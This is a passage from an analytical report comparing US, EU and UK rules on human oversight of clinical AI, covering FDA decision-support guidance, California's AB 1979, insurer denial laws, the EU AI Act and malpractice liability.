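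The text supports Cooley. The FDA deleted the level of automation and the urgency of the decision from its explanation of the recommendation criterion, and the correction of 29 January removed a further reference to time-critical decisions. But the agency says it still considers both factors under independent review. It says software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software has to meet all four criteria, so a product that fails a test is excluded whichever criterion the test falls under. The new leniency towards single recommendations doesn't help urgent tools either, since it applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

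The move makes the urgency test easier to defend legally. After the 2022 guidance came out, the lawyer Brad Thompson criticized the test as something Congress had not written, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. The four criteria indeed contain nothing about time. The 2022 claim that urgent advice is not a recommendation was a stretch, but a regulator can reasonably claim that a nurse with two minutes to act can't independently review an algorithm.

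The FDA offers little evidence for its concern about automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency still relies on a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Later trials with physicians, such as the one by Qazi and colleagues, support the general concern much better, but they don't show that urgency makes the bias worse, because Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case.

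The FDA also dropped its 2022 claim that people may be more likely to accept a single answer than a list of options. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did the opposite, adopting GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone. Although this was one trial with one model, it is a good reason not to treat a list as a safeguard.

Gonzalez and Newberger thought it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without seeking public comment. They see a push towards deregulation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. How far the FDA has deregulated depends on the product. Software that reads images or raises urgent alarms still counts as a device, but developers of tools that give a single recommendation or a risk score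 for less urgent decisions have gained a good deal of freedom.

### Three products under the test

The table applies the 2026 criteria to three of the FDA's examples: the kidney program, a sepsis alarm, and a program that marks abnormalities on a scan and rates their severity.

| Criterion | Guideline matcher | Sepsis alarm | Image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: no images or signals | Meets | Meets | Fails |
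| Medical information | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Recommendation to a professional | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Independent review | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

The guideline matcher can be used in patients' care without FDA review. If its developer added a feature that read kidney scans, that feature would be a device. The program would also lose its exemption if it stopped showing which guidelines it used, because the clinician could no longer review the recommendation.

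A **sepsis alarm** detects a life-threatening condition and prompts somebody to act quickly, so it does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation, even though it uses ordinary information from the patient's record. If it also analysed hourly readings from a monitor, it would fail the data and medical information criteria too. The FDA does not name any product, but Epic's sepsis model closely resembles this example. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that emergency risk scores often go unregulated, so a hospital can't assume that the agency has examined a particular alarm.

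**Image reader.** This program is a device because it analyses a medical image, even though the radiologist can independently review the result. The FDA doesn't mention that review, but it assumes the software in its examples meets every criterion it isn't said to fail. Koios DS, the thyroid software, is also a device on this basis, because the FDA lists judging the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule among the functions that fail the data criterion.

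A different thyroid program could avoid FDA review if the endocrinologist looked at the scan and typed in that the nodule was cystic with a smooth margin, and the program then used published guidelines to propose a diagnosis for the report. This resembles a program that the FDA says it will leave alone, in which software works from a radiologist's written findings and a professional finalises the result. The exemption applies only if the endocrinologist, not the software, interprets the image.

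The law therefore doesn't correspond well to how easily a clinician can check the output. The FDA regulates software that reads medical images, even though a radiologist who doubts the result can look at the same scan. Yet it may leave a five-year risk score unregulated when a physician usually can't recompute it. This is partly reasonable, because a mistake about five-year risk usually leaves time for more tests. But many people take preventive drugs for years because of such a score, and a small error could affect all of them.

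When a product is a device, the FDA reviews evidence about it, and a change control plan can cover later updates. The agency doesn't supervise how each clinician uses the device, which is mostly a matter for the states.

### California's AB 1979

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), they must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever decision support informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person.

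The law defines a clinical decision support system as AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This definition includes software that reads images or raises urgent alarms, which the federal exemption excludes. A California clinic therefore has duties towards its staff when it uses Koios DS, even though the FDA has cleared the software. The law exempts automated documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as a message that a patient's record has been updated.

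Earlier drafts were stricter. The 19 March version prohibited the use of AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). Read literally, it would have banned most clinical decision support, including the image-reading software that radiologists already use. By 23 April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill instead required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output.

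Legislators then weakened that version in three ways. They replaced the duty to ensure that a professional exercises judgment with a duty to ensure that the professional retains the ability to do so. They required only reasonable steps towards that goal. They also deleted the ban on decisions based solely on the software's output. The 2 July version already had the "reasonable steps" wording, and the Medical Board of California's analysis of that version lists the board's position as neutral.

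Suppose an endocrinologist approves 40 software reports in ten minutes. Under the April draft, the clinic would probably have broken the law, because nobody exercised independent judgment. Under the final law, the clinic could reply that the endocrinologist was free to disagree with any report. The state's licensing boards might argue that a clinic allowing 15 seconds per report has not taken reasonable steps to preserve that freedom, but the digest sets no minimum time for review. Of the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set out, the law protects authority to disagree much more clearly than time or knowledge.

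Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the final law as requiring steps to ensure that a professional "exercises" judgment, wording that is closer to the April draft. The firm also lists a ban on AI directing unlicensed staff to perform licensed functions. That ban appeared in the March draft, but the digest of the signed law does not mention it.

National Nurses United, the union that sponsored AB 1979, says in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the bill would protect patients and nurses' judgment from untested AI. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill as unnecessary, arguing that professionals already keep full oversight and responsibility, and that medical standards and licensing boards already protect their judgment. The hospitals are right that a doctor could already refuse to follow a program. But those older duties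 fall mainly on the individual professional, and AB 1979 adds a duty for the institution that buys the program and sets the pace of work.

Holland & Knight reports that a violation can count as unprofessional conduct, and physicians who break the rules answer to the state's medical boards. The relevant board may seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law also requires companies that offer health care chatbots to consumers to follow the state's medical confidentiality rules.

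### The bias law and the two vetoes

Newsom also signed SB 503, which takes effect the same day. According to Holland & Knight, it requires developers and users of clinical decision support to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with foreseeable risks of biased impacts, such as worse care for people of a particular race, sex or age, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Developers must give clinics documentation on the systems' training data, performance and intended uses, and clinics must then monitor the systems' effects.

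SB 503 addresses a problem that AB 1979 can't solve, which is that error rates can differ between patient groups in ways that Abulibdeh and colleagues think individual reviewers will miss. Monitoring by the clinic is a reasonable response. But a small practice may see too few patients from each group to detect such a difference, so it will have to rely heavily on the developer's documentation.

California's governor vetoed AB 2575. According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding an AI output or relying on it, and would have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing in their defense in court that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of responsibility.

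Holland & Knight reports that Newsom gave two reasons for this veto. He considered the "solely based on" standard impractical, and he said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) notes that his message did not discuss the provision on legal defences, so his view of it is unknown.

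Both of the governor's objections have merit, but a different standard of proof and a medical adviser could have met them. Suppose a nurse declines to start the rapid fluids that a sepsis alarm recommends because the patient has heart failure. If the hospital later dismisses her both for this and for arriving late, she would struggle to prove that the override was the sole reason, and an official would need some medical knowledge to judge whether she was right about the fluids. Without the bill, she has to rely on existing employment law and on AB 1979, which requires the hospital to preserve her ability to disagree but gives her no new way to complain about retaliation.

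Another new law, SB 947, may help her slightly. From July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. For example, a hospital that used software to rank nurses by how often they overrode the alarm could not dismiss the lowest-ranked nurse based on the ranking alone.

SB 903, the other vetoed bill, would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions in psychotherapy. It would also have prohibited AI from conducting therapy directly unless the FDA had cleared it. Newsom objected that the bill was broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace therapy. Bihorac writes that Newsom also objected to requiring a professional to approve routine screening results. In both veto messages, Newsom praised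 the bills' goals and invited the legislature to try again.

### Illinois and Texas

Illinois had already enacted restrictions like those in SB 903. Under a law signed in August 2025, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Illinois requires approval of individual AI outputs only in therapy, while California will require clinics in every field to keep it possible to disagree with the AI.

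A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they act within their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they are using it. The review duty is more definite than California's, because a practitioner who never looks at the AI's work has clearly broken it. But the duty falls on the practitioner, so a hospital that leaves no time for review could more easily blame the doctor.

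### When insurers deny coverage

An insurer can also stop treatment by refusing to pay for it. Many insurers use software to sort requests for treatment, predict how long a patient will need care, or match claims to coverage rules. Several laws allow the software to help but require a clinician to make any decision to deny coverage.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not AI, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must account for the individual patient's history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other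 source. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that Utah's SB 319 similarly requires professionals to base insurance determinations on their own medical judgment. Utah is nonetheless experimenting with AI that renews prescriptions on its own.

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that serve about half of the people on Medicare, to have a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise review a denial based on medical necessity before issuing it. In a 2024 memo, the federal Medicare agency explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone; it has to look at the patient's actual condition.

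These laws require human review of denials but not approvals, which makes sense if the main concern is patients going without care. A wrong denial can send a frail patient home too early, and winning an appeal months later won't undo a fall in the meantime. Wrongly approved care usually costs the insurer money, though it can also mean needless surgery.

Two lawsuits allege that insurers let software make these decisions in practice. In November 2023 the families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

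The families' best-known figure is that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Their complaint calls this the program's error rate, but also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 patients were denied care and 20 appealed, 18 would win. Those results would be weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because patients with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals this rare would also correct very few of the wrong denials.

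In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The plan documents had stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families can therefore argue that replacing those people with software broke the contract, even without a statute on AI. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done so.

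Doctors did sign the denials in the case against Cigna, which patients filed in California in July 2023. ProPublica had reported that a program called PxDx matched claims against lists of accepted treatments and that Cigna's doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it affects payment after treatment and does not deny anyone care. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

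300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each and would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A law that required only a doctor's signature would permit the faster method. Arizona requires an individual review with independent judgment, which would be very hard to do in 1.2 seconds. To prove a violation, though, a regulator would need the insurer's records of how long each review took.

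## What European and British rules require of human oversight

The European Union regulates diagnostic software whether or not a clinician reviews its output, whereas in the United States a developer can sometimes keep software outside federal device law by letting clinicians check its reasoning. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law that covers most sectors, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides this duty between the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it. These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices.

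### How a diagnostic tool becomes high-risk

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a program that flags a nodule on a lung CT scan. The program gives an 87% probability of malignancy and shows the radiologist a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

The AI Act classifies such a program through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on device safety. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

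Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. All three classes need an outside assessment, so the lung program is high-risk even in class IIa. It probably belongs in class IIb or higher, because its output can lead to surgery.

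The program must also count as AI, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Many products combine AI with such rules. Koios DS, for example, uses AI to describe a thyroid nodule and a published points scale to turn the description into a score. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, told the European Commission that the Commission's draft classification guidelines could leave the legal status of these mixed devices uncertain.

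### What the maker has to make possible

Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do and gives examples of how the lung program's maker might comply.

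| Article 14 | Possible measure in the lung program |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | State how many cancers it misses at each nodule size, and warn when a scan differs from those used in testing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hide the result until the radiologist has recorded a reading |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain what 87% means and for which patients it holds |
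| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Remove a rejected finding from the draft report |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Provide an off switch that returns scans to the ordinary queue |

A heat map alone would do little to help the radiologist interpret the output. Ankolekar points out that it shows which regions the algorithm weighted most heavily but not how the algorithm interpreted them.

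The clause on automation bias requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of that bias, so a maker might claim to have met it with a paragraph in the manual. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even a training course did not ensure that physicians caught the AI's errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve each result. The Act requires two people to confirm separately the matches made by some systems that identify individuals remotely by their faces or other physical traits, but it has no equivalent rule for medical devices. A program that screened retinas without a doctor could therefore comply if people could monitor, overrule and stop it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

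### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital using the lung program would have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it would also have to make sure the data suit the program's intended purpose. That could mean checking the image format, the problem that ruined the first silent trial in Toronto.

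The hospital must also monitor how the program performs. If it has reason to think that the program endangers patients even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also tell staff and their representatives about the program before introducing it in their workplace.

Van de Sande and colleagues set out four conditions for real oversight: knowledge, authority, the ability to intervene and time. Article 26 clearly covers the first two, and Article 14 covers the third. Time is the least well covered. A radiologist could argue that "support" in Article 26 includes enough time to look at each scan, but the article sets no minimum and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

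The hospital has to keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That may be too short if a missed lung cancer comes to light a year later. The logs also might not record the radiologist's own first reading or how long the review took.

### The new dates and the failed exemption

The AI Act's strictest duties were originally due to apply to most AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*). In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. A key reason, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), was that many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were unfinished. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by 29 July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

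Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which includes the lung program. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date applies to some clinical AI.

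The postponement for devices is one year, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) describes it as running from August 2026, which would make it two years, but that was the Act's general starting date, and devices already had a further year.

Some products will have longer to comply, because Article 111(2) generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin until their design changes significantly. This gives the maker of the lung program a reason to start selling before August 2028 and then to put off a major redesign, even one that would find more cancers.

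The European Parliament had wanted more than a delay. On 26 March 2026 it adopted an amendment that would have moved the MDR and similar laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The Act's duties don't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, legislators have to write them into each sector's own rules. The lung program would still have needed approval under the MDR, but Articles 14 and 26 would not have bound its maker or the hospital.

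The final law left medical devices in Section A, Taylor Wessing reports, so their makers must comply with both the AI Act and the MDR. Machinery got an exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. Device makers' complaint about overlap is fair, because the MDR already requires them to reduce the risk of errors by users. But the MDR mostly covers makers and sellers, so hospitals, which decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, would have escaped nearly all the new oversight duties if Parliament's version had passed.

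### The Article 22 paradox

The AI Act places duties on companies and hospitals. A patient who wants to challenge an automated decision might instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Related articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

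Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

Suppose the lung program clears two patients who both have cancer. Nobody looks at the first patient's scan, so that patient can invoke Article 22 and ask for a person to reconsider. A radiologist approves the second patient's result after five seconds. This isn't a real review, but the patient has no clear right to demand one because a person has apparently already considered the result. Losing the right would matter little if the radiologist had studied the scan, because the patient would have had a real review and someone who could explain it.

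European law partly closes this gap. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about a cancer probability that radiologists almost always follow. The argument is harder in medicine, because the radiologist has the scan as well as the score, and the patient would need evidence of how the radiologist used them.

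Ankolekar also writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of recommendations from high-risk AI. This seems to overstate the right for most medical devices, because Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient sorted by an emergency triage system might rely on it, but the lung program's patients could not, because that program is high-risk through Annex I.

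Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful. Ankolekar suggests that an explanation should cover what the system recommends, how certain the recommendation is in practical terms, where the system is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Developers and hospitals could check whether patients can answer questions about these points after the appointment. A clinician who has simply deferred to the program would have trouble explaining them and might only repeat its conclusion.

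### Britain's plans

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under rules written for ordinary devices. Makers classify many AI products as Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without an outside assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, concluded that some of these products may need more scrutiny before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

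An independent commission led by NHS doctors published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports broad public support for AI in healthcare on certain conditions, including meaningful human oversight. In workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority and human oversight was a critical condition. Human oversight can reduce accuracy if reviewers override too many correct outputs.

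The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. This resembles Utah's phases for prescription renewals, but in Britain the national device regulator would run the scheme. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

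Other proposals concern the people who oversee AI. The MHRA would advise makers on human factors (how people use and misuse a device) during design and testing. HSSIB, England's health safety investigations body, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Healthcare providers would have to ensure their staff are trained to use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Contracts between makers and providers would state who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden once a tool is in use.

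techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology industry's trade association, summarises the underlying principle as nobody being left responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out much existing review. A clinician who signs off a risk score without being able to recompute it is already in that position.

Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but the law has not yet changed. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) describes the timetable. The MHRA promised draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026. By spring 2027 it is to consult on which software counts as a device and publish a full plan for carrying out the recommendations. A working group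 will try to settle how makers, providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility.

### What the NHS asks now

*Accelerating AI in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Capsticks, says NHS providers already have to investigate an AI supplier before signing a contract and make sure the tool meets the standards of the MHRA and the data protection regulator. They must also train staff in what the system can and cannot do, and staff must use clinical judgment when interpreting its output. Using AI does not reduce the provider's duty of care.

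An older NHS standard for health software, DCB0160, is more specific about how to prepare. It requires the deploying organisation to have a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case before the software goes live. For the lung program, the log might list "radiologist accepts a false negative" as a hazard, and the safety case would have to explain what reduces that risk. If the only safeguard is that a radiologist reviews every result, the safety officer can ask how often radiologists catch such errors.

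These local duties matter most for tools that the MHRA doesn't regulate. HTN reports that the MHRA's recent guidance does not class voice software as a medical device if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The agency advises users to consider carefully what safe deployment requires. Britain therefore relies on clinicians to review the output of some software outside device regulation. England's safety investigators have begun to examine how hospitals use this software.

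### Oversight as a duty and as an exemption

Under US federal law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review its recommendations. EU law first treats the software as a device, then requires its maker and user to make human oversight possible.

EU and American rules differ most for software that gives advice without reading images or raising urgent alarms. For example, the FDA may leave unregulated a program that uses machine learning to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease. In the EU, the same program would need an outside assessment under the MDR, and a version launched after August 2028 would also have to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. A hospital using it would have to appoint competent overseers and monitor its performance. American federal device law imposes no similar duty on the hospital, and California's AB 1979 requires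 only reasonable steps to preserve a professional's judgment.

The kidney program that matches patients to treatment guidelines would probably be a medical device in the EU, though it isn't one in the United States. But if it only follows rules that people wrote, it isn't AI under the Act, and Articles 14 and 26 don't apply. This is a limit of the European approach, because a clinician can follow a bad recommendation from fixed rules as readily as one from machine learning.

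The European duties cover more of what goes wrong in practice, but they require extra assessments that may delay useful tools or keep small companies out of the market. The American exemption is cheaper, but it depends on clinicians catching errors that they often miss in trials. Neither the EU nor the US sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. The EU could set one, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" and the technical standards behind the Act were still being prepared when legislators postponed it. Those standards could require makers to test how many planted errors clinicians catch when using their products, and to publish the results.

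## Who is liable when a reviewed recommendation harms a patient

European oversight duties and the FDA's device rules mostly apply before a tool has harmed anyone. A patient harmed by a recommendation that a clinician approved usually has to sue for compensation, typically claiming negligence. No US federal statute divides responsibility between physicians and AI systems (AJMC, 2026), so American judges apply rules developed for human mistakes and defective products.

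### What the patient has to prove

A patient suing for negligence must show that four things are each more likely than not: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the patient was injured, and the breach caused the injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances. Treating doctors clearly owe their patients a duty, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

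Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how these elements apply to AI advice. In one of their examples, an oncologist must choose a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, closely followed that example in an experiment, with a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks and an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The hospital's AI tool reads the patient's file and recommends one of these doses, and the oncologist decides.

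A claim can fail on causation even when the oncologist made a bad choice. Suppose the patient dies after receiving 900 mg, and experts agree that 4,500 mg would have raised her chance of survival from 30% to 45%. She would probably have died on either dose. In England, and in US states that strictly apply the ordinary "more likely than not" rule, her family could not prove that the lower dose caused her death. Other states allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

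Liability for a careless review also requires causation, meaning that a proper review would have changed the treatment. If the oncologist approves 900 mg without opening the file, but a careful colleague would have given the same dose, the carelessness did not cause the harm.

### One dose, eight outcomes

Price and colleagues varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it. The table applies these three factors to the two doses and assumes that an oncologist who rejects the recommended dose gives the other.

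| AI recommends | Patient needs | Oncologist gives | Patient | Oncologist liable under current law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg (follows) | Unharmed | No |
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg (rejects) | Harmed | Probably |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg (follows) | Harmed | Probably not |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg (rejects) | Unharmed | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg (follows) | Unharmed | No |
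| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg (rejects) | Harmed | Probably not |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg (follows) | Harmed | Probably |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg (rejects) | Unharmed | No |

The AI's recommendation doesn't change the liability shown in the last column. The oncologist is probably liable if 4,500 mg harms the patient, whether or not the AI recommended it, and probably not liable for any harm from 900 mg. If the AI correctly recommends 4,500 mg and the oncologist gives 900 mg instead, the patient is harmed but probably has no claim. This is because courts judge negligence by comparing the oncologist with competent colleagues, who would also have given 900 mg.

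Suppose the tool recommends 4,500 mg for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. An oncologist who always follows it harms 20 patients and is probably liable to all 20, while one who always gives 900 mg harms 80 and is probably liable to none. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way for physicians to use medical AI is to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

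The scheme is a prediction, because there was essentially no case law on medical AI when it was written. It also assumes that everyone knows what standard care is, which is often untrue. Jurors may also apply the rule less strictly than the scheme predicts. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, participants judged an oncologist who had wrongly accepted the unusual dose slightly more reasonable than one who had wrongly rejected it.

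### If using AI becomes standard care

The standard of care changes with what competent doctors do. Expert witnesses describe current practice to the court, and professional guidelines or FDA clearance can influence what they say. If most oncologists came to rely on the tool's doses, two rows of the table could change. An oncologist who followed a wrong recommendation of 4,500 mg would probably be protected from liability, because colleagues would have done the same. One who rejected a correct recommendation of 4,500 mg might become liable.

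The law will probably protect doctors for following an AI's advice before it penalises them for rejecting it. Many US states accept treatment that a respectable minority of the profession would give. That rule could protect doctors who give the AI's dose while they are a minority, and later protect those who still give 900 mg. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected reliance on AI to become a defence well before courts held physicians liable for rejecting its advice.

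Physicians might also come to have a duty to consult the tool, though not to follow its recommendation. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent if they fail to use a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. An oncologist who read the recommendation, gave 900 mg instead and recorded a good reason would meet this duty, while one who never opened the program would not.

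Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think American clinicians may sooner have to ask whether a patient has taken advice from a chatbot. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of what it told them.

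Suppose the cancer patient has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice, and the chemotherapy drug raises blood pressure. Accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, but that question may not reveal a drug she has stopped taking. Etkin and Joralemon recommend adding a short question about chatbots to the intake interview, checking any advice the patient reports, and recording why the clinician accepted or rejected it.

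Asking the question takes little effort and could prevent serious harm, but physicians don't yet have a legal duty to ask it. Etkin and Joralemon base the duty on ordinary malpractice law, which requires physicians to act as a prudent physician would. If most physicians still don't ask, a patient will struggle to prove that not asking was negligent.

### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be liable for its doctor's negligence or for its own. It is liable when employees are negligent in the course of their work. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that. In both cases the doctor must have been negligent, so the claim fails if the oncologist gave the standard dose.

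A claim against the hospital over how it chose, configured or monitored the tool doesn't depend on the doctor being at fault. Suppose the tool recommends 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 60 kg patient should get 900 mg. The hospital's record system sends her weight in pounds, and the tool treats 132 as kilograms and recommends 1,980 mg. The oncologist approves that dose in a batch of orders.

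The oncologist should probably have noticed a dose more than twice the usual one. But the hospital connected the two systems, and it could have found the fault by testing them with one patient whose dose it already knew. The developer may share the blame for letting the program accept a weight without checking the unit.

American courts generally compare a hospital's conduct with that of an ordinary hospital. Hospitals have to check doctors' competence before appointing them and periodically afterwards, and a patient could argue that hospitals owe similar care when they buy software. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it, so a hospital that had tested none of its tools would find it harder to argue that testing is unusual.

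Courts have not settled how far this duty extends. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for a defective product chosen by the doctor. It left open whether the hospital had to investigate the implants' safety, partly because the hospital might only duplicate the FDA's work with less data. That concern is weaker for AI tools the FDA never reviewed, and it hardly applies to faults such as the mix-up of units, which only the hospital can find.

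A hospital may also be negligent if it fails to maintain software after installing it. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software performed administrative functions, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. This can help patients, because many states place extra procedural requirements or limits on malpractice claims.

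### Obstacles to suing the developer

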